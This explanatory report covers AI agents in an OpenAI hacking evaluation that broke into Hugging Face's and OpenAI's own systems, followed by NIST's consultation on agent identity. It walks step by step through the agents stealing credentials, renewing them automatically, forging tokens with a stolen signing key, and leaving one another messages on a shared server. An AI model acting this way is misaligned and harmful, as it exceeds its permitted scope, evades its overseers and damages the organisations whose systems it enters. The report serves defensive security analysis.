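The agents were taking a hacking test and went looking for the answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might store. Hugging Face counted 17,613 actions from 9 to 13 July in its replay of the incident. Most failed, and according to Delinea only 271 belonged to the phases that reached internal systems.

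OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, and the main model was a research prototype trained for persistence. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, restoring the instructions and software from its coding product Codex cut the models' tendency to break into systems outside the test to less than 1% of its original level. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The incident therefore can't show how often agents given ordinary work would behave like this.

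The incident is better evidence of what each credential allowed, because Hugging Face's systems applied the same checks whatever model sent the request. An outside attacker with a comparable model could also run it without OpenAI's safeguards. The incident is not unique. According to Delinea, Anthropic soon disclosed that three Claude models had entered three organisations' production systems during misconfigured tests, using techniques as basic as exploiting weak passwords.

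The agents at Hugging Face were intruders who misused credentials belonging to ordinary programs. Agents also misused a credential at OpenAI, but the company had given it to them.

### Six credentials

| Credential | Lifetime | What it allowed | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database password | Static | Reading an internal database | 11 July, 19:59 |
| A machine's cloud credentials | Temporary, with automatic replacement | Listing cloud resources and acting as the machine in its cluster | 11 July, 17:33 |
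| Cluster tokens | 24 hours | Creating pods anywhere in the cluster | 11 July, by 19:53 |
| Secret object with 136 keys | Different for each key | Entering the private network and other systems | 11 July, from 20:23 |
| Connector credential | Long-lived | Administrator rights on several clusters | 11 July, 22:43 |
| Signing key | Until Hugging Face replaced it | Creating valid identity tokens | 12 July, 09:50 |

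The clock times for 11 July come from Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), and the last comes from OpenAI.

The database password was in an environment variable of a worker, a program that processes uploaded datasets. According to OpenAI, an agent first obtained a worker's environment variables at 04:38 on 11 July. By 05:04 an agent had posted credentials from Hugging Face to the agents' shared message board.

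The agents logged in to the database more than 15 hours after that first disclosure. If the password had expired after one hour, the early copy would have been useless by then. But the agents had already been running commands on workers for almost four hours, so they could have read the current password instead.

The workers ran on AWS machines, which obtain temporary credentials from the kind of internal address that the agent attacking Perplexity tried to reach. Hugging Face had not blocked its pods from using that address, so an agent that controlled one pod could obtain the whole machine's credentials. The agent used them from outside addresses to list parts of Hugging Face's cloud. It also used them to identify itself to the Kubernetes cluster as the machine.

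That identity had fairly narrow permissions. OpenAI describes one agent that could read details of its own machine and pod, while the cluster refused its requests for wider lists and for stored secrets. But the machine's identity could also request tokens for other accounts, including one belonging to the storage driver, the software that attaches disks to pods.

The storage driver's tokens lasted 24 hours, and Hugging Face had given the driver permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. The agent used that permission to take full control of 11 machines. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* points out that deleting the agent's pods would not have been enough to stop it, because they restarted automatically.

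### Why renewal defeated expiry

At Hugging Face, the agents automated the renewal of stolen credentials. Each time their control program started on a worker, it sent back that machine's current cloud credentials, so each newly captured worker supplied fresh credentials whether or not the old ones still worked. OpenAI found that agents ran code on 41 workers.

The agents could have renewed the cluster tokens almost as easily. About 42 hours passed between the takeover of the machines and the last recorded action, at 14:14 on 13 July. Two 24-hour tokens would cover that period. If the tokens had lasted 15 minutes, the agents would have needed about 170 of them, and requesting them would have added about 1% to their recorded actions.

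The intrusion ended after Hugging Face's security team cut the agents' network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Shorter token lifetimes would have been useful from then on. If the agents had found another way to reach the cluster, a 24-hour token requested just before the last action could have worked until the following afternoon, while a 15-minute token would have expired by 14:29.

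### One object with 136 keys

At 20:23 on 11 July, an agent read a Kubernetes secret object, a named entry that contained 136 keys. Kubernetes grants permission to read such an object as a whole, so an account that needed one key could also read the other 135. Hugging Face traces everything the agents did later in the intrusion to this read.

One of the keys could add devices to Hugging Face's VPN, the private network that connects its internal systems. An agent used it an hour later, and agents added devices 181 times over the campaign. If the key had expired after 15 minutes, that first attempt would have failed.

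However, the agents could then have read the object again. If Hugging Face had replaced all 136 keys every hour, the agents would have needed 42 reads of the object to keep current copies of every key until the end of the intrusion. That is 0.2% of the number of actions they actually took. If each key had been in its own object, they would have needed 5,712 reads.

Separate objects help only if the permissions are separate too. An account allowed to read every object could still collect all the keys, although several thousand reads would be easier to notice than 42. If each program could read only its own object, the agents would have had to take over many more accounts to get the same keys.

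### The shared connector credential

The object also contained the credential for an internal connector, a broker that gave access to Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face had used one credential for all the clusters and given it administrator rights. Delinea quotes the company as admitting that it "had wrongly provisioned that broker".

The agent gained administrator rights on two clusters within one second of using this credential, and later reached most of the others where it had the same rights. OpenAI, however, says the connector listed about 54 clusters but confirms administrator-level access to only one of them and the creation of a pod in another.

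The first reported read of the object was at 20:23, more than two hours before the connector was used, so a one-hour credential copied then would have expired. A credential read again at 22:43 would have worked, because the agent then needed only one second, and no practical lifetime is shorter than that. A separate credential for each cluster would have protected the other clusters at any lifetime, as long as the credentials weren't all stored in the same object.

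### Stolen signing keys

Anyone who steals an issuer's private key can sign valid tokens with any name and expiry date. If services reject tokens older than 15 minutes, the thief can sign a new one every 15 minutes. The thief keeps access until the services stop accepting the key.

The secrets the agents collected at Hugging Face included such a key. Delinea, citing Hugging Face's timeline, reports that Hugging Face saw forged tokens used only to read the agent's own private datasets. OpenAI later reported that an agent used a forged token to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. OpenAI's report is probably more complete on this point because OpenAI could examine its own agents' records, which Hugging Face did not have in July.

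Sender constraint offers little protection if a thief has the issuer's private key, because the thief can create a new key pair, bind a forged token to its public key, and prove possession of the matching private key.

In a similar theft at OpenAI on 13 July, agents took the key that signed administrator tokens for Artifactory, a software package server in the company's research environment. The key still worked six days later, when agents using a different model found the key material, along with code for forging tokens, in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read. They signed a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to keep a hidden program on the server, because they could create new credentials at any time.

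Replacing the key and having the server reject the old one during those six days would have prevented this second use. A weekly schedule, like Amazon EKS's, would have had about a six in seven chance of replacing the key in time. Short token lifetimes let the server reject the old key sooner. To avoid interrupting legitimate programs, an operator has to keep accepting the old key until the last token signed with it expires, which takes up to 24 hours with 24-hour tokens but only 15 minutes with 15-minute tokens.

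Delinea recommends keeping the key in a separate service that signs tokens on request and never releases the key. An intruder might still obtain signatures while inside the system, but could not steal the key. In September, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA finalised recommendations on how to issue, check and revoke tokens securely, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

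### 956 secrets at OpenAI

On 19 July, agents at OpenAI obtained credentials for the company's cloud and used them to read 956 secrets from a cloud-hosted secret store, which OpenAI does not name. The secrets included master keys for Artifactory and credentials for the sensors of a security monitoring tool. OpenAI says that these events played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face and that its customers' data was not affected.

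A monitoring alert reached OpenAI at 12:03. OpenAI says the secrets were read at 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. At one secret per second, an agent with a single 15-minute token could have read 900 of the 956 without renewing it. Limiting the role to the few secrets its job required would have reduced the loss much more than a short token lifetime. Limiting how many different secrets one caller may read in an hour would have too, since few programs need hundreds.

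Hugging Face's experience supports the case for narrow roles. According to Delinea, Hugging Face's systems refused 84 operations by the agents against its credential store and cluster keys. The agents had valid credentials in both companies' clouds, but their credentials at Hugging Face did not permit these operations.

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable account of the 956 secrets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the AI evaluator's employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, covers 26 June to 13 July.

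### Shared credentials and attribution

Before the intrusion, OpenAI had given many of its research programs the same Artifactory credential so that agents could fetch software packages. The agents used it to leave one another messages on the server, without exploiting any flaw. If a log records only a shared credential, a reader can't tell from it which agent wrote a message.

It is less clear how much the shared credential hindered OpenAI's investigation. The company does not say that it caused a delay, and other records may have identified individual test runs. OpenAI removed the credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July, after agents had used it to gain administrator rights. Delinea makes a stronger claim about Hugging Face's connector, arguing that sharing a credential makes it impossible to tell which cluster used it.

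On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

### What other controls might have changed

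The ratings below estimate how much each change, made alone, would have reduced the agents' use of each credential during the intrusion. They are judgments, because nobody has repeated the intrusion with different credentials.

| Credential | Shorter lifetime | Narrower scope | Sender constraint | Separate storage | No pod access to machine credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database password | Some | Some | Little | Much | None |
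| Machine's cloud credentials | Little | Much | Some | Little | Much |
| 24-hour cluster tokens | Little | Much | Little | Little | Much |
| Object with 136 keys | Some | Much | Some | Much | Uncertain |
| Connector credential | Little | Much | Some | Some | Uncertain |
| Signing key | None | Some | None | Much | Uncertain |

The "shorter lifetime" for the signing key refers to the tokens it signs, and a narrower scope for the object means that each account could read only the keys it needed.

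According to Delinea, the most effective single change is to block pods from accessing the machine's credentials. In Hugging Face's account, the agent needed those credentials to act as the machine, and it needed the machine's identity to request the storage driver's tokens. Blocking access to the credentials would therefore have stopped this sequence before the agent took over the machines.

OpenAI's report says that an agent used a compromised worker's cluster token to read the connector's credential. If that token already had permission to read the credential, blocking the machine's credentials would not have protected the connector. The agents also tried thousands of other actions, and might have found another route after a refusal.

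Narrower permissions would probably have helped at more points. If the storage driver had been unable to create pods throughout the cluster, its tokens would have been much less useful, even with a 24-hour lifetime. A cluster rule against pods that can control their host machine would have provided a second check, but Hugging Face had no such rule.

Sender constraint would mainly have helped when agents copied credentials and used them elsewhere. If the machine's credentials had required a private key held in its hardware, requests from outside addresses would have failed, but requests from the machine itself would not have. Sender constraint would have protected the keys in the object only if the matching private keys had been stored somewhere else.

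A broker for the database would have kept the password out of the worker's variables, so the agents could not have copied it at 04:38. But once they controlled the worker, they could still have sent any query the broker allowed.

### What limited the damage

Several controls held, and none of them depended on a credential's age. According to Delinea, the machine's role did not allow any of the changes the agent tried to make to cloud resources. The agent had marked the destructive requests as dry runs, which test a permission without making the change, so they would not have destroyed anything even if the role had allowed them.

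The main production database accepted connections only over a private link and from approved addresses, and the agents never reached it. They did read the internal database whose password they had stolen, but Hugging Face found no sign that they changed it or copied it in bulk. An agent also changed a private code repository and got an automated job to run its code, according to OpenAI, but nothing from that change reached a released product.

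The two companies describe the data loss differently. Hugging Face identified five datasets of benchmark solutions as the only customer content the agents reached. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI adds that agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns that data may have left even though the logs show no bulk extraction. The database finding therefore doesn't rule out smaller copies.

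### Changes at both companies

Hugging Face has blocked all pods from accessing the machines' credentials. It shut down the connector to rebuild it and gave workload identity to the programs that still lacked it. The company also plans to limit which networks its credentials work from and to flag tokens used from unexpected places. Its monitoring had detected the attack but rated the alert too low to call the staff on duty, so the company changed its alerts to reach someone within minutes.

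OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment where the tests ran. It is limiting outbound network access across its research systems and requires high-risk model code to run in isolated virtual machines. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent accesses them, and tools that let staff stop a class of tests at once.

During the cleanup, Hugging Face replaced credentials across its infrastructure, even on clusters the agents had never accessed, and rebuilt a core cluster as a precaution. Delinea, which sells expiring credentials, argues that they would have made much of this unnecessary. The argument is reasonable for stolen copies once the intruder is out. With one-hour credentials, Hugging Face could have let most of the copies expire, but it would still have had to replace the signing key before it could trust any new token.

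## What surveys and the NIST consultation report

Hugging Face and OpenAI described their credentials in detail because agents had misused them. Most companies have no such reason to publish how their agents log in, so outsiders have to ask. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments on agent identity and received more than 600 responses. The responses are useful evidence of what organisations want and where they disagree, but they don't measure how many companies follow each practice.

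### What NIST asked

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds working examples of security systems from commercial products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed building such an example for agents and was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April.

Booth and colleagues ask about use cases, identification, authentication, authorization, auditing and prompt injection. An identity token can't settle several of their questions. They ask how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how an agent might convey what it intends to do. They also ask whether a user may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. For example, an agent that can read a staff directory and an anonymous salary table might work out one person's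 pay.

None of the questions is about how long a token should last. The closest are about how to issue, update and revoke keys, and whether the details in an agent's identity should change with each task. NIST covers lifetimes in its token guidance, which Booth and colleagues plan to apply.

The concept paper's six candidate standards include MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM). SCIM lets a company create, update and remove identities across many systems automatically. It doesn't authenticate anyone or grant access, but it could help with South's concern that the identities of retired agents may survive in a forgotten system.

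The sixth, Next Generation Access Control, represents policies as a graph linking users, objects and their attributes, and can change a policy when an event occurs. A company could use it to end an agent's access to a customer's records when somebody closes the support case. Access would then match the duration of the work more closely than it would with a timer, as long as the agent can't keep the case open itself.

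The project will begin with agents that a company runs for its own office work, security or software development. It won't initially cover agents from untrusted outside sources.

### The responses and the present stage

Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. That number shows strong interest, but the responses can't be counted as votes because organisations chose whether to reply, and one response may come from a large coalition or a very small group. Some respondents also propose their own products as the solution.

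NIST's summary of the comments is on a new online resource hub, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".) NIST now reviews feedback as it arrives instead of setting a deadline. This fits a request in industry comments published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy for early guidance and frequent revisions as agents change.

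The NCCoE is still soliciting comments on the project and has not yet drafted a project description. Galluzzo's conference session on 10 November referred to a planned demonstration. The project is meant to produce a practice guide based on systems built in the NCCoE's laboratories, so companies that want a tested NIST example for agents will have to wait.

In the meantime, the token guidelines that NIST (2026) finalised in September are available. NIST is also publishing a series of articles on agent identity. The first, published in August, discusses common mistakes. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on 27 October.

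### NIST's case for existing standards

NIST's August article *Back to the Future* argues that companies are repeating old mistakes in their hurry to deploy agents. Its topics come from comments on the concept paper and conversations with industry, so it also indicates which concerns NIST took from the consultation.

Giving an agent a person's own password is a mistake because the logs then can't show which of them acted. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. This is harder for consumer services, because an online shop doesn't control its customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from a customer who uses the same password. The FIDO standards body is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes that work as early.

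NIST also objects to long-lived keys, which are often the fastest way to get a prototype working. Many agents run only briefly, and NIST wants their credentials to be equally short-lived. A 90-day key lasts 12,960 times as long as an agent that runs for ten minutes. Revoking the credential when the agent stops would avoid this, and nobody would have to predict how long the task will take. An agent that runs for weeks would still need a time limit on its credential, because otherwise it would keep the same one for weeks.

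NIST doesn't suggest that short lifetimes are enough. It also wants tokens to have narrow permissions and a named audience, and it recommends DPoP to protect against token theft. It warns that a company can adopt modern protocols and still grant overly broad access. Even an agent with strict limits may find and use a forgotten credential, as the agent at PocketOS did. A company therefore has to both limit the agent's own token and look for old keys wherever the agent can read.

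Developers often run agents on their laptops under their own user accounts. Such an agent can do whatever the developer can, and the company has no central record of it. NIST suggests running it in a container or inside a hardened harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls which actions it can take.

The article's last warning, which South shares, is that people will approve frequent requests by reflex, as some do when attackers flood their phones with login prompts. MCP also has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent ask the user for more information. An agent could use it to ask for a password, which would undo the benefit of giving the agent a short-lived token. MCP's documentation warns against such requests, but the warning only works if developers follow it.

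### How common these practices are

NIST calls credential sharing a common pattern but gives no percentage. In its concept paper, it asked companies what they use agents for, not how many of their agents use static keys. Astrix's analysis of open-source MCP servers comes closer to such a figure, finding that about half relied on static keys or personal access tokens. But it counts each published server equally, however many people use it.

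A survey of companies could estimate the shares that use shared accounts, static keys, short-lived tokens or separate agent identities, but the results would depend heavily on how the question was worded. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, of which 95 use 15-minute tokens and five share a permanent key. It would report static keys if asked whether any of its agents use them, but short-lived tokens if asked for its main method.

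How a survey recruits respondents affects how well its results apply to other companies. If 40% of 300 randomly chosen companies report using static keys, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. If a security vendor recruits the 300 from its own customers, the likely error could be larger, because those customers may differ from other companies in ways that can't be measured from the sample. Readers therefore need to know who paid for a survey and how respondents were recruited.

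Even honest survey answers probably understate the use of static keys, because the form is often filled in by a security manager who may not know what developers keep in files on their laptops.

Questions about incidents are even harder to answer accurately. If an agent uses an employee's account, the company may record the agent's mistake as the employee's. Companies that give agents separate identities can recognise more agent incidents, so they might report more and look less safe in a comparison, even if their agents behave better.

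### Whether to adapt the standards or replace them

Many of the responses NIST received favour building on existing standards. In recommendations published by the trade group The Digital Chamber, Beaudet and Rufrano ask NIST to extend OAuth, SPIFFE and similar standards instead of replacing them. They blame excessive permissions on a failure to separate identity from authorization. Their explanation fits the Hugging Face intrusion, where the storage driver's identity was genuine but its permissions were far too broad.

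NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran a separate consultation on securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarized the responses and reports a consensus that NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several respondents, including Okta and Cloudflare, wanted agents to have unique credentials, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told the same consultation that people expect detailed decisions from identity systems whose use and deployment are still maturing. On that view, part of the problem is that companies haven't yet deployed existing standards.

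In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), SpruceID accepts OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM as a foundation but finds them insufficient when agents work across organisations. It also objects that OAuth can require a person to set up a new connection for each interaction. SpruceID proposes adding verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that an agent keeps in a digital wallet and presents to any service that trusts the issuer.

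SpruceID would give each agent a lasting identity and issue permissions for one task or session at a time. This is sensible because investigators could follow an agent's actions over months, while each permission would expire when the task or session ended. But the lasting identity would need strong protection, since anyone who stole its private key could request new permissions in the agent's name.

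SpruceID also wants services to be able to verify these credentials offline, which makes them hard to revoke, as with any self-contained token. It proposes published status lists that a service can download and keep. A service that downloads the list once an hour could accept a revoked permission for up to an hour.

When an agent needs more access, SpruceID would send the request to a person or to another agent that a person has authorised to approve it. Using an approving agent would show people fewer prompts, but injected text in the request could manipulate that agent too. A fixed policy would be safer for any decision that a rule can cover.

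Other respondents want larger changes. Aegis Labs (2026) argues that identity systems designed for people and service accounts do not fit agents well, and proposes a third class of actor with its own authorization model. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) would require an agent to obtain a behavioural safety certificate before acting in sensitive settings. Project Navi proposes separate containers for an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged program that carries out the work.

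Commenters on the August article raised similar objections. One wrote that permissions control an agent's reach "but not what the agent does with the permission". Another, from the company Hushmesh, argued that an agent inherits the weaknesses of whoever runs it, including their staff and key management, and that these weaknesses accumulate when agents from several companies work together. Hushmesh wants a new architecture that would let other companies verify what an agent depends on.

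The objection about permissions is correct, but a new standard would face the same difficulty. If Danielle's agent may post comments, a service still has to decide whether a particular comment serves her purpose, and classifying the agent as a third kind of actor doesn't settle that. A behavioural certificate could show that an agent performed well in tests, but the agent may behave differently when it reads hostile text missing from those tests. Extending the existing standards is therefore the better choice for work inside one company, especially since companies can begin with software they already run.

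The case for something new is stronger when an agent works across companies. The receiving company must decide whether to trust another organisation's account of the agent, its user and each handover, and existing standards don't yet provide a widely deployed way to verify all of this. SpruceID suggests that NIST compare OAuth delegation with verifiable credentials on a task that spans banks, health providers and government records. This test could settle more of the dispute than another round of comments. But NIST's initial scope excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so a successful first demonstration would mostly confirm that the standards work where South already expects them to.

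The dispute was still active in November, when the IETF met in San Francisco. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes discussions of agent identity in the OAuth and workload identity groups and in a session on tracing delegation. Flanagan found much of the discussion familiar from decades of work on authentication and delegation, and asks what identifying an agent means for the person it serves. A token that names both the agent and the person helps investigators, but it also reveals the person to every service that receives it. If the person's name isn't needed for the decision, a pseudonym that the issuer can trace would reveal less.

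### Reported practice and recommended designs

The table compares the practices NIST criticises with the designs that NIST and others recommend.

| Practice | Recommended design | What the design leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a person's password | A separate agent identity, and a token that names both | Whether the person wanted this action |
| A permanent key sits in a file | A short-lived, sender-constrained token, or a broker if the service accepts only a key | Harmful requests the agent makes itself |
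| One broad role covers every task | Permissions limited to the current task | Harmful uses of a permitted action |
| The agent runs under the developer's account | A container with its own identity | Misuse of any files and secrets the developer shares with the container |
| A person approves every step | Approval only for irreversible actions | A person who approves without reading |

The consultation can't show how well any of these designs works. For example, SpruceID expects narrow permissions to limit the damage from prompt injection, but its response contains no test. Hagverdiyev's experiment, in which the narrower token allowed no improper requests, is much better evidence for that claim.

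Companies could adopt much of the middle column now, since OAuth, SPIFFE and DPoP are already available. Much of the delay is probably because less secure methods are more convenient. A commenter from Atsign, which sells an alternative, wrote that each bad practice began as the fastest way to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon. NIST similarly says that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.
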